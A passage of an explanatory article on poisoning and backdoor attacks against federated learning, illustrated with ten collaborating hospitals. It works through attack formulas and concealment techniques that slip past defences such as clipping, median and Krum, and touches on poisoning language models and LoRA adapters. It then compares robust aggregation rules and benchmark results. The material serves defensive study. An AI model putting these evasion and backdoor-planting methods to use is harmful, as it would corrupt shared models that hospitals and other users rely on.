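For n equal participants, a learning rate η, a current model w and a model X that the attacker wants to install, the same calculation gives

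Δ_attacker = (n/η) · (X − w) − sum of the honest updates.

The attacker receives the shared model w from the server and has trained the malicious model X in advance, but usually can't see the honest updates. If the attacker leaves them out of the formula, it sends 50 instead of 41, and the result is 5.9 instead of the intended 5. The error is smaller late in training, because honest updates shrink and partly cancel. If they add up to 0.2 instead of 9, sending 50 gives 5.02.

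The number of training examples offers another way to gain weight, because each participant reports its own. If the nine honest hospitals have 1,000 scans each, an attacker who claims to have 36,000 only needs to send 6:

(9,000 × 1 + 36,000 × 6) / 45,000 = 5.

Model replacement can work in a single round, but it is easy to notice. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, repeated the attack on handwritten characters. The shared model's accuracy on ordinary inputs jumped from 39 to 74 per cent in one round, presumably because the attackers had trained their replacement thoroughly. A server that tracks accuracy would detect the jump. The backdoor's success rate also fell by 40 per cent within 40 rounds.

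### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A very simple classifier shows how a backdoor can leave accuracy unchanged. It computes

score = 2t − 8m,

where t measures the evidence for a tumour and m is 1 if the scan has the attacker's mark and 0 if it doesn't. A positive score means "tumour". A scan with t = 3 scores 6 without the mark and −2 with it, so the mark hides the tumour. The hospitals' test scans have no marks. For them m is always 0, and the classifier gives the same answers whether the second weight is −8, 0 or 100.

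Honest training doesn't repair the weight either. The gradient for a weight is the output gradient multiplied by the input, as in the division attack on updates, and here the input is 0, so the nine honest hospitals send 0 for this weight in every round. An attacker who wants to move it from 0 to −8 can send −80 once or −1 in each of 80 rounds.

In real networks, the weights that respond to the backdoor's trigger mark also serve other purposes, so training by honest participants disturbs the backdoor to some extent. This is why most backdoors fade once the compromised participants stop taking part, as Vassilev and colleagues observed.

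### Ways to stay inconspicuous

An update of 41 among nine updates of 1 is easy to spot, and a server that clips updates would shrink it. Attackers have responded in several ways.

An attacker can keep the update's length within the normal range and send it repeatedly, like the hospital that sends −1 for 80 rounds. This requires regular participation over many rounds, which is possible through a compromised hospital but not through most compromised phones.

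An attacker can also hide malicious updates within the normal variation among honest ones. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) proposes an attack that does this. For each parameter, the attacker estimates the average μ and standard deviation σ of the honest updates from the participants it controls, then sends μ − zσ with a fairly small z. Suppose nine honest hospitals send 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, which average 1.0. An attacker who sends 0.5 is closer to that average than the hospitals that sent 0.4 and 1.6, so a rule that removes the most extreme values would remove those two first. The attacker's value lowers the average only from 1.0 to 0.95, but the attacker can do the same to millions of parameters in every round.

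An attacker planting a backdoor can choose a trigger that honest data seldom contain. A compromised hospital could, for example, mislabel scans of patients with a rare type of implant rather than add a mark to scans. The other hospitals have few such scans to correct the error with, and because the implant itself is the trigger, nobody has to tamper with a scan later. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) explored backdoors of this kind.

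*Neurotoxin* (2022) describes an attack that places a backdoor in the parameters that honest updates hardly change. The attacker finds these parameters by comparing successive versions of the shared model, then confines its own update to them. Later honest training is then less likely to overwrite the backdoor.

### Four recent attacks

Newer attacks develop these ideas further. Lai and colleagues plant a backdoor with CollaPois. Three other attacks aim at general damage. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) presents PoisonedFL. *Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) strengthens older attacks by concentrating them in a small part of the model. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues), from the same 2026 conference, introduces BAPerturb. All four teams simulated the participants.

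| Attack | Participants and data | Malicious share | Defences | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CollaPois | 5,600 with short texts; 3,400 with handwritten characters | 0.1, 0.5 or 1% | 4 | the shared model; the compromised participants' data |
| PoisonedFL | 1,200 honest ones; four image datasets and one of customer purchases | 240 fake participants, about 17% of the total | 8 | the shared model in each round |
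| Poison pill | 50 with digits or clothing; 30 with photographs | 10 or 20% | 8 | the shared model; the compromised participants' data and normal updates |
| BAPerturb | 1,000 with digits or photographs; 3,400 with clothing | under 50%, no exact figure | 12 | the shared model; apparently also the type of defence |

In CollaPois, the attacker pools the compromised participants' data, adds a trigger to some of it and trains a complete model X with the backdoor. Whenever the server selects a compromised participant, that participant sends

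Δ = ψ · (X − w),

where ψ is a random number between 0.9 and 1 that makes the updates harder to recognise. All compromised participants therefore pull towards the same model.

The attack needs few compromised participants. If 1 per cent of the 5,600 text participants are compromised and the server selects 1 per cent of all participants per round, a round has only about a 43 per cent chance of including a compromised one. Even so, the backdoor worked on up to 89 per cent of triggered inputs when the server used differentially private training, and on up to 92 per cent when it limited the length of updates. Two stricter defences did more to stop the attack but often ruined the model. Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours, cut accuracy on ordinary inputs by 25 per cent on average. The other, which reverses changes that too few participants agree on, cut it by 62 per cent.

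With 0.5 per cent of participants compromised (28 of the 5,600), the attack's success rate averaged 86 per cent among the worst-affected quarter of honest participants. This figure is high partly because Lai and colleagues selected that quarter by how well the attack worked. They still have a good reason to look at subgroups. Many of their tests let participants adapt the shared model to their own data, so an average over everyone could hide serious harm to a few.

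In the PoisonedFL attack, the attacker draws a random plus or minus sign for every parameter at the start, and all the fake participants push in those directions until training ends. This works because a model becomes useless if it moves far enough in almost any random direction. Earlier attacks recalculated their direction in each round. When Xie and colleagues measured one of them, more than 40 per cent of its signs changed from one round to the next in the later part of training, so its steps largely cancelled out. Over a thousand steps of 0.01, a parameter moves by 10 if the sign stays the same, but typically by only about 0.3 if the signs are random.

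The attacker can also use the model that the server sends to every participant to check whether its updates are being filtered out. It compares the sign of each parameter's change over the last 50 rounds with the sign of the change in its own updates. In a model with a million parameters, about 500,000 signs would match by chance, with a standard deviation of 500. If 502,000 match, the updates are almost certainly getting through. If the number is close to 500,000, the attacker makes its updates smaller and tries again.

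On handwritten digits, PoisonedFL raised the error rate from between 2 and 5 per cent to between 75 and 90 per cent against all eight defences. The best result for any defence was FLAME's on the purchase data, where the error rose from 12 to 28 per cent. A server could look for participants whose signs never change, but Xie and colleagues report that the attacker can evade this check by flipping a small share of the signs at random, with little loss of effect.

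The main reason for doubt is the number of attackers needed. Someone would have to add 200,000 fake phones to the keyboard company's million to reach the same ratio. Xie and colleagues point out that a laptop can imitate many phones, so the difficulty depends on how the company admits participants.

The poison pill changes only a thin path through the network, with one neuron or filter in most layers. The attacker starts at a random neuron and follows the strongest connections, so the path contains influential parameters rather than the rarely changed ones that Neurotoxin targets. The attacker then uses an existing attack to calculate harmful values for this path alone, inserts them into an estimate of an honest participant's update, gradually cuts the path's connections to the rest of the model, and adjusts the whole update until its length and direction look normal.

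Guo and colleagues combined the pill with four older attacks. The results below are for pictures of clothing spread evenly among 50 participants. The server uses Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates.

| Older attack | Error with 10% malicious, without pill | With pill | Error with 20% malicious, without pill | With pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-flipping | 10.8% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 76.4% |
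| Trim | 11.1% | 33.4% | 13.9% | 63.8% |
| Krum | 11.4% | 28.3% | 18.9% | 71.5% |
| Min-Max | 11.8% | 36.1% | 43.1% | 66.8% |

The error without any attack was about 10 per cent. The columns for 10 per cent malicious participants apply to the ten hospitals, if one is compromised. Its attack could still triple the error rate but would fall far short of destroying the model. Concealing an attack can also weaken it. When the server used plain averaging and 20 per cent of participants were malicious, the sign-flipping attack produced an error of 94 per cent by itself and 67 per cent with the pill.

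BAPerturb treats every defence as a boundary around the updates that the server will accept. Some defences discard updates outside the boundary, while others only give them less weight. The attacker uses the shared model's last change to estimate the centre of the accepted region, looks for an update near the edge, and then flips the signs of some of that update's values. On photographs in ten categories, the attack reduced the model to random guessing, an error of 90 per cent, under seven of the thirteen ways of combining updates that Zhao and colleagues tested.

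These results are hard to apply to a real project because the paper reports only that fewer than half of the participants were malicious. An attack that needs 40 per cent of participants to be malicious would be irrelevant to most threat models. The paper also defines the attack's success rate as one minus the model's accuracy, so errors made by a model that nobody attacked would also count as success.

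The four papers do not agree on which defences work. FLAME held the error on photographs to 18 per cent against BAPerturb, but the error reached 80 per cent under PoisonedFL and between 54 and 87 per cent with the poison pill. Results can differ widely even for the same attack and defence. Against a defence that takes the median of the updates, Baruch and colleagues' attack left the error on photographs at 34 per cent in Xie and colleagues' tests, no higher than without an attack. The error was 74 per cent in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which used a larger network and five passes through the local data per round instead of one. A project therefore can't judge its risk from a published success rate and has to test attacks on its own model and settings.

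### Why heterogeneous data helps the attacker

Attackers can all push the model in the same direction, while honest updates partly cancel out because participants have different data. Suppose a round includes 990 honest phones and ten compromised ones, each sending an update of length 1, and the attackers' updates all align, giving a sum of length 10. If the honest updates also all point the same way, their sum has length 990, and the attack has little effect. If the honest updates point in random directions, their sum has a length of only about √990 ≈ 31, and the attackers' sum is almost a third of that. Real updates fall between these cases, because the model would not improve unless honest updates agreed to some extent.

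Lai and colleagues derive a minimum share c of compromised participants for CollaPois to move the model closer to X in one round:

c ≥ (2 − σ² − μ²) / (a + b + 2 − σ² − μ²).

The formula for the share of participants an attacker needs assumes the worst case for the attacker, in which the honest updates push against the attack. In it, μ is the average angle in radians between the honest updates and the line along which the attackers push, σ is the standard deviation of that angle, and a and b are the limits for ψ. With limits of 0.9 and 1 and a negligible σ, an attacker would need about 34 per cent of participants at an average angle of 57 degrees, but only 1 per cent at 80.6 degrees. Above 81 degrees the formula gives negative numbers because it uses an approximation that fails near a right angle, so it is better evidence of the trend than of the exact share.

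The measured effect of uneven data was much smaller than the formula might suggest. CollaPois succeeded on 83.3 per cent of triggered inputs with the most uneven data and on 79.9 per cent with the most even. The trend was slightly reversed with one of the methods for adapting the model to each participant. Most of the attack's strength in these tests must have come from the attackers' coordination.

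Heterogeneity had a clearer influence on which participants were most affected. Among participants with handwritten characters, the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time for the worst-affected 1 per cent and 32 per cent for the least-affected half. The worst-affected participants had the mix of characters most like the attackers' own. If the hospitals adapt their shared model locally, a hospital whose patients resemble those of the compromised one may therefore face the greatest risk.

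Uneven data also make an attacker harder to detect, because a defence that tolerates larger differences between honest participants' updates must also tolerate a larger shift by the attacker. In the example with nine hospitals, if the differences between their updates doubled, the attacker could double its shift from the average and look no more unusual than before.

### Language models that several parties train

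None of the four papers tests a model that writes text. CollaPois comes closest, using a fixed term as the trigger in an attack on a model that classifies the sentiment of short messages. The attack's success is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could make a report-writing model leave out a finding.

The scaling formula also applies to language models, because it works on each parameter separately. If the hospitals froze a language model and trained only adapters, an attacker would have far fewer parameters to replace. LoRA adapters also multiply two tables of parameters together, which can magnify an attack. In the simplest case, each table contains a single number that starts at 1, and the server averages each table separately. An attacker who raises both averages to 3 changes the product from 1 to 9. With ten participants and honest updates of 0, this takes an update of +20 to each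 number, while reaching 9 by changing only one number would take an update of +80. Real adapters are much larger, so the gain will vary, but a limit on the length of updates may restrain an attacker less than it seems to.

In their central experiments, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model regardless of the amount of clean text. This result is a less certain guide to federated training because they mixed the poison into one dataset. One hospital's poisoned documents would shape only that hospital's update, which the server then averages with nine others. A compromised hospital could compensate by enlarging its update or by using many more poisoned documents, but the hospitals cannot work out how many from the figure of 250.

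### No documented attack on a working system

No one appears to have publicly documented the poisoning of a deployed federated system. Xie and colleagues mention Google's next-word prediction on Android phones only as an example of a system an attacker could try to join with simulated phones.

Researchers disagree about how realistic the attacks are. The lack of documented cases gives the sceptics only weak support, because a successful backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, and an operator who uses secure aggregation cannot inspect individual updates afterwards. Attackers have also had few targets like the ten hospitals, because few separate organisations have trained models together so far.

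## Choosing a rule for combining updates

Plain averaging lets a single hospital change the shared model by any amount, because the server adds in every update at full size. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a calculation meant to stay accurate when some updates are malicious. Researchers often call the senders of such updates "Byzantine", an older term for parts of a system that may fail in any way, including by sending false information. Most of these rules require the server to read individual updates, which secure aggregation hides, so the hospitals can't simply use both.

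### Limiting the length of an update

Norm clipping is the simplest rule. The server shrinks every update longer than a limit C to that length and then averages as usual. Differentially private training uses the same clipping step but also adds noise.

Suppose nine honest hospitals send +1 for a parameter, the tenth is compromised, and the clipping limit C is 2. Without clipping, the attacker could send 41 and raise the average to 5. Clipping reduces the 41 to 2, so the average is (9 + 2)/10 = 1.1. If the attacker sends a large negative number instead, clipping changes it to −2, and the average is (9 − 2)/10 = 0.7. The average therefore stays between 0.7 and 1.1, whatever the attacker sends.

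Clipping slows an attacker down but doesn't stop one who returns in later rounds. The backdoor in the simple tumour classifier needed a total change of −80 to a weight that honest hospitals leave alone. With a limit of 2, that takes 40 rounds. The limit applies to the length of the whole update, so an attacker who spreads an update of length 2 evenly over a million parameters can change each by only 0.002. Clipping therefore restricts an attacker who wants to shift the whole model more than one who needs to change only a few parameters.

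The limit can't be very low either. With C below 1, the server would also shrink the nine honest updates and training would slow down.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Other rules compare the updates with each other. In the formulas, n is the number of updates and f is the number of attackers the operator expects.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter k separately: median(Δ₁ₖ, …, Δₙₖ).
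- The trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, discards the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2f.
- Krum compares whole updates. It gives update i the score Σⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², where j runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to i, and keeps only the update with the lowest score.

Suppose five honest participants send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0, and two attackers join them. The table shows the result for two attacks, with f = 2.

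| Rule | Both attackers send 10 | Both attackers send 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.57 | 0.94 |
| Median | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Krum | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 (a tie) | 0.8 |

The three robust rules cope well with the crude attack, but all do worse than the plain average against the subtle one. Krum does worst because the attackers' two values and the honest 0.8 lie close together and so get the lowest scores. Sending 0.8 lowers the median to 0.9, as far as sending −10 would, and it looks honest. The attackers can repeat this small shift of 0.1 in every round, and over 100 rounds it would add up to 10 if the honest participants' later updates did not counteract it.

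### A reference from trusted data

FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares each update with one that the server computes itself. The research institute would need a small set of scans whose labels it trusts. In each round it trains on them to get its own update Δ₀ and gives every hospital a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the two updates, or zero if the cosine is negative:

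tᵢ = max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δ₀)).

It then rescales all updates to the length of Δ₀ and averages them with the trust scores as weights:

Δ = Σᵢ tᵢ · (‖Δ₀‖/‖Δᵢ‖) · Δᵢ / Σᵢ tᵢ.

If the institute's update is (1, 0), a hospital that sends (3, 4) gets a score of 0.6, and its update shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). One that sends (−5, 0) gets a score of 0 and has no influence.

The rule doesn't need an honest majority, but it needs trusted data that resemble the participants' data. A hospital might get a low score just because it uses a different make of scanner. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *BackFed* that keeping clean data on the server contradicts the privacy guarantee that federated learning is supposed to give. The objection is weaker for the institute, which could use public scans or scans from consenting patients, than for a keyboard company that would have to collect private messages.

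The limits that each rule has on paper are generous:

| Rule | Attackers tolerated on paper | Out of ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | no fixed limit, but the possible harm grows with their share | – |
| Median | fewer than half | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | fewer than half, and no more than f | 4 |
| Krum | n must be at least 2f + 3 | 3 |
| FLTrust | no fixed limit, if the trusted data are suitable | – |

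"Tolerated" here means that the attackers can't move the result arbitrarily far. They can still do harm, as the attack with 0.8 shows. The limits are also of little use when honest updates differ widely.

### When an honest minority looks like an attack

Suppose five participants send an update of 1 and two send an update of 6. All seven are honest, but the two treat patients with a type of tumour that the others rarely see. The average is 2.43, while the median, the trimmed mean and the update Krum selects are all 1. These last three rules exclude the minority's updates, so the finished model may miss that type of tumour.

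Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They gave 20 honest participants data in which each digit was rarer than the one before. When they mixed the data evenly, every rule reached almost 98 per cent accuracy or more. When they divided the data unevenly, accuracy under the median rule dropped to 80 per cent, because the model had learned only the two or three most common digits.

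They also devised the mimic attack, which exploits such differences by having all attackers copy the updates of one honest participant. Suppose three honest participants send 1 and four send 6, so the median is 6. If two attackers copy a participant who sent 1, the median drops to 1, while the average falls only from 3.86 to 3.22. No filter can recognise the copies as malicious from their content, because they are identical to an honest participant's updates.

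The table gives the accuracy on heterogeneous data in per cent. In the mimic attack, 5 of 25 participants were malicious.

| Rule | No attackers | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Centred clipping starts from a guess v of the right answer, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far each update can pull away from it:

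v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (Δᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖Δᵢ − v‖).

With v = 1 and a radius τ of 2, the five 1s and two 6s give 1 + (2 + 2)/7 = 1.57, so the minority keeps some influence. But two attackers who each send 10 would produce the same result, because the rule counts any value more than 2 above the guess as exactly 2 above it. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centred clipping for practical use. Its theoretical guarantee covers up to 10 per cent of attackers, so one compromised hospital out of ten is just within the limit. The operator also has to find a suitable radius, and Karimireddy and colleagues had only rules of thumb for choosing one.

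Bucketing sorts the updates into random groups, often pairs, averages each group and applies the chosen rule to the averages. Averaging brings the values closer together (a 1 and a 6 become 3.5), but it also lets one attacker contaminate a whole group. With ten hospitals in five pairs, one compromised hospital affects 20 per cent of the inputs instead of 10, and two in different pairs affect 40 per cent. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that random grouping may not reduce the differences in a particular round, because similar updates may land in the same group, and that an attacker can do the most damage in those rounds. The paper's own method, which averages each update with its nearest neighbours, estimated the average of the honest updates more accurately in its tests.

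### An error that no rule can avoid

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved a limit for every possible rule. Let δ be the attackers' share and ζ² the heterogeneity, meaning the average squared distance between one honest participant's gradient and the average honest gradient. For any training method, there are cases in which the squared gradient of the final model, which would be zero at the best solution, is at least of the order of

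δ × ζ².

More rounds of training don't reduce it.

The seven updates, five 1s and two 6s, show why. If the 6s are honest, the right answer is 2.43, and if they come from attackers, it is 1. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The best compromise is halfway, at 1.71, which is wrong by 0.71 either way, a squared error of 0.51. Here δ is 2/7 and ζ², with all seven honest, is 5.1, so their product is 1.46, and the unavoidable squared error is about a third of that. If the two participants differed twice as much from the rest, ζ² would be four times as large and the unavoidable error of 0.71 would double.

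Training can still reach the best solution if the model is large enough to fit every honest participant's data at once and the differences between participants stay small enough along the way. When the model can fit all the honest data, honest gradients shrink towards zero as training proceeds, so an attacker who keeps sending large updates stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues think such a fit is possible in most realistic settings. It is less certain for the hospitals, because if two of them label borderline nodules by different standards, no model can match both.

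The theory also concerns the model's overall accuracy, which a backdoor that affects one scan in 10,000 hardly changes. A rule can therefore satisfy the theory and still fail to block the backdoor.

### Attacks designed for a particular rule

Early tests of robust rules often used crude attacks, such as random noise or updates with reversed signs. An adaptive attacker knows the rule and calculates the most harmful update the rule will accept. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang et al., 2020) presents such attacks on Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. Against Krum, for example, the attackers send nearly identical updates, so that each has close neighbours and therefore a low score. The attacks substantially raised the error of models trained with all three rules, and also with Bulyan, which selects several updates with Krum and then takes their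 trimmed mean.

*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) introduced the Min-Max attack, in which the attacker moves an update as far as possible in a harmful direction while keeping it no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. For honest values between 0.8 and 1.2, that distance is 0.4, so the attacker can go down to 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, the value that lowered the median to 0.9. The attack isn't specific to one rule, because it is hard to design a rule that accepts all honest updates but rejects this one.

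In Guo and colleagues' tests with a fifth of the participants malicious, the Min-Max attack did serious damage under Multi-Krum even without the poison pill, while simple sign-flipping did hardly any. Testing only sign-flipping would have made Multi-Krum look safe.

The same problem affects *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026), which compares its own rule with three others. When 20 to 30 per cent of participants were attackers, all three, including plain averaging, kept an accuracy of more than 98 per cent on handwritten digits. A single unrestricted update can move an average anywhere, so the attack must have been weak. With 50 per cent attackers, plain averaging still reached 81 per cent accuracy, while the geometric median reached only 71 per cent. The paper left out Krum because one wrong choice of update could reduce accuracy to almost nothing.

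### BackFed's comparison of attacks and defences

Results from different teams are hard to compare because they use different datasets, numbers of attackers and training settings. BackFed is a benchmark that puts 14 backdoor attacks and 17 defences through the same procedure. Its five datasets include photographs, handwritten characters and posts by Reddit users. In the main tests, the attacker controls 10 per cent of the participants, and the server selects participants at random. Training starts from an already trained model, and for 300 rounds the attacker's participants poison it whenever they are selected. Training then continues without them for another 300 rounds to measure how long the backdoor lasts. BackFed assumes that the server has no clean data of its own, which excludes FLTrust.

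Before running the tests, Dao and colleagues read other teams' published code and found errors that exaggerated some results. A3FL, an attack that keeps adjusting its trigger to the current model, allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and became significantly less effective once the team corrected this. The code for Neurotoxin used the same data to plant the backdoor and to measure its success. 3DFed contained a mistake that made DeepSight, one of the defences it was tested against, worse at spotting malicious updates.

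Other attacks worked only under favourable conditions. In a distributed attack, each malicious participant plants one part of the trigger. This attack was designed on the assumption that the server selects all the attackers together. With random selection, it did worse than an ordinary fixed trigger of the same size. The success of Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two methods for making backdoors last, depended on whether the malicious participants shared one dataset. Attackers who have taken over separate phones would normally have different data.

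The defences also had problems. The table's first four results columns give the percentage of triggered photographs on which the backdoor worked. For repeated attacks, this percentage is averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The last column gives the accuracy on handwritten characters when there is no attack.

| Rule | Fixed mark, repeated | Rare examples, repeated | A3FL, repeated | One enlarged update | Accuracy without attack |
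|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 58.2 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 99.4 | 74.8 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 73.3 |
| Median | 59.5 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 49.8 | 54.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 57.3 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 70.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 75.8 | 68.2 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 0.0 | 27.9 |

Norm clipping completely stopped the single enlarged update but did little against repeated attacks, as the ten-hospital example would suggest. The trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging against all three repeated attacks. Krum worked well against the repeated fixed mark but failed against the enlarged updates, which resembled each other and so counted as close neighbours. The robust learning rate, which reverses changes that too few participants agree on, had some of the best figures but left the model useless, with an accuracy of 27.9 per cent. Under this rule, the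 backdoor's success rate also swung far from its average, reaching 100 per cent at some point in each repeated attack on photographs.

Defences that try to detect and discard malicious updates mostly fell short as well. Against the fixed mark on photographs, FLAME caught only 11.5 per cent of the malicious updates, and 96 per cent of the updates it rejected were honest. Multi-Krum was the best detector on photographs, where it caught 83 per cent, but it caught only 26 per cent on handwritten characters. Dao and colleagues had also given it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have.

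On photographs, every rule except the robust learning rate failed completely against IBA, an attack that trains a separate model to generate its triggers. These triggers worked up to 60 per cent of the time even before the attackers had poisoned anything, so they are partly adversarial inputs, which can cause errors in any deployed model. No rule for combining updates can be expected to remove that weakness.

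Dao and colleagues recommend that developers design future defences specifically against such optimised triggers. They also recommend a server learning rate of 0.4 to 0.6. At a high rate, a backdoor takes hold quickly, but honest updates also erase it quickly once the attackers have gone. A rate of 0.1 slows both. The learning-rate advice comes from tests with a fixed mark and plain averaging. It suits the keyboard company, whose compromised phones come and go, better than the hospitals, where a compromised member takes part in every round and the model has no chance to recover.

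The later version of *BackFed* adds that most of the attacks need so much computing time that a server could hinder them by setting a deadline for updates. It also finds that some defences take too long to combine updates or reduce accuracy too much. A deadline adds little overhead, but it would also exclude honest phones that are slow.

### How realistic are the attacks?

Some researchers think that federated learning on phones is much safer than the attack papers suggest. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun and colleagues found that norm clipping and a little random noise stopped the backdoors they tested without reducing overall accuracy. They assumed that honest participants also have correctly labelled examples of the inputs the attacker is targeting, so honest training works against the backdoor. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar and colleagues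 looked at attacks on overall accuracy. They argued that an attacker could realistically control far less than 1 per cent of the participants in a large commercial system, and that simple, low-overhead defences are enough against so few.

Limiting the size of each update can leave a single attacker with little influence on the average. If one of the 1,000 phones in a round is malicious, the others send +1 and the limit is 2, the attacker can lower the average only from 1 to (999 − 2)/1,000 = 0.997. Chen and colleagues' criticism of experiments with a fixed number of attackers in every round and the errors that BackFed uncovered also support this conclusion.

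*Attack of the Tails* (2020), one reply to Sun and colleagues, challenges the assumption about honest participants' data by having attackers choose inputs that are rare in that data. Norm clipping did not stop such a backdoor in BackFed's test with handwritten characters, where it worked on 92 per cent of its targets under plain averaging and 94 per cent with clipping. However, the attackers made up 10 per cent of the participants in that test, far more than the sceptics consider plausible.

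Lai and colleagues' attack got past a limit on the length of updates using only 1 per cent of participants, and attackers who imitate phones, as Xie and colleagues suggest, could control a larger share.

These findings are compatible because the two sides mostly study different attacks. The sceptics have the better case on attacks that lower general accuracy, because the attacker has to outweigh many honest phones. Their case is weaker for backdoors triggered by rare inputs, because few honest updates counteract them. If the keyboard company makes it hard to register fake phones, clipping is a sensible first defence that reduces accuracy only slightly.

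Among the ten hospitals, neither a small share nor random selection limits a compromised member. Honest hospitals also differ from each other more than a rule can easily allow for. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) report that the median, the trimmed mean, FLTrust and FLAME all become much less effective when data differ greatly between clients or there are many attackers, because malicious and honest updates are then hard to tell apart. They have an interest in showing that such defences fail, since they are promoting a method for use afterwards, but their explanation agrees with the theoretical limit.

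### Four to six real hospitals

Most tests artificially divide a standard dataset among 20 to 100 participants. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) instead used medical data from separate institutions: heart-disease records from four hospitals, breast-cancer records from six regions and images of skin lesions from six centres. He tested eight rules in 54,214 training runs and made each institution the attacker in turn.

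Some rules don't work with so few participants. Krum needs at least five to withstand one attacker, so the four heart hospitals can't use it. They can use the trimmed mean, but it equals the median because trimming leaves only the two middle values. Ten hospitals would be enough to avoid these problems under all eight rules, assuming one attacker.

Counting participants is not enough if the rule weights them by how much data they hold. One centre held 53.4 per cent of the skin images. In a weighted median, the middle of the total weight always falls on that centre's value, so the other five have no influence even when everyone is honest. The smaller centres gained almost nothing from taking part, and the model's accuracy on the second-largest centre's own patients was 43 per cent, compared with 74 per cent under weighted averaging. The same would happen with the three hospitals from the first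 example of federated averaging. The largest had 60 per cent of the scans, so a weighted median would return its update of +0.10.

When a large hospital attacks, the others are harmed by the attack itself and by the loss of its honest data. Malkani separated the two effects by repeating the training without that hospital. The table shows the results when the largest skin centre attacked. Accuracy is averaged over lesion types, and losses are in percentage points.

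| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Loss from missing data | Loss from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 49.6% | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Average, weighted by data | 54.8% | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Median, equal weights | 44.3% | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Median, weighted by data | 48.9% | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Centred clipping, equal weights | 49.4% | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Centred clipping, weighted by data | 54.6% | 15.6 | 16.1 |
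| Trimmed mean, weighted after trimming | 48.8% | 12.1 | 3.0 |

With equal weights, the median and centred clipping kept the loss of accuracy from the attack itself below 4 points. Most of the total fall came from the missing images, which no rule can replace, so someone who looked only at the total might discard a defence that was working. Weighting centres by the amount of data they held raised accuracy when every centre was honest, but it made an attack by the largest centre far more damaging. The trimmed mean avoided most of this extra damage by discarding extreme values before applying the weights.

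The rules also differed in how much they reduced accuracy when there was no attack. Krum, which keeps one centre's update and ignores the other five, reduced accuracy on the skin images from 49.6 to 23.2 per cent. The median reduced it by about 5 points, and centred clipping by almost nothing.

The rules reduced the influence of the hospital with the most unusual updates. In the heart data, this was the smallest hospital, which had 30 patients in the training set and about half its normal influence under the unweighted median. In the skin data, it was the largest centre. A robust rule can therefore be unfair to a project's large members as well as its small ones.

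Average accuracy almost entirely hid the harm from one attack. Malkani used a version of Baruch and colleagues' method that keeps the malicious update one standard deviation from the honest average. On the heart data, it did the least damage of all the attacks on average. With plain averaging, the worst-served honest hospital lost practically nothing, but with the median, which is a robust rule, that hospital lost 9.5 points.

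Malkani recommends centred clipping with equal weights as the best compromise across the three datasets, and reporting accuracy separately for every hospital. His evidence is limited because he trained only simple linear models, using features from a ready-made network for the skin images, and some of the breast-cancer regions had fewer than five deaths in their test data. He also did not test backdoors, which are the ten hospitals' main worry. Still, his tests are closer to their situation than any test with a hundred artificial participants, and centred clipping also did well in Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments.

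Equal weights also help the hospitals because an attacker gains nothing by exaggerating its number of scans. Malkani assumed that every institution reports its true number. Equal weights do reduce accuracy when everyone is honest. With plain averaging, the loss was 5.2 points on the skin images, 3.4 on the heart data and 0.6 on the breast-cancer data.

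## Admitting participants and checking updates the server cannot read

Every robust aggregation rule gets weaker as the attackers' share of the participants grows, and an attacker who can register fake participants can choose that share. A project therefore has to control who may send updates, and zero trust suits this well. An admitted participant can still send a harmful update, though, and a server that uses secure aggregation cannot read individual updates to look for one.

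### Participants that don't exist

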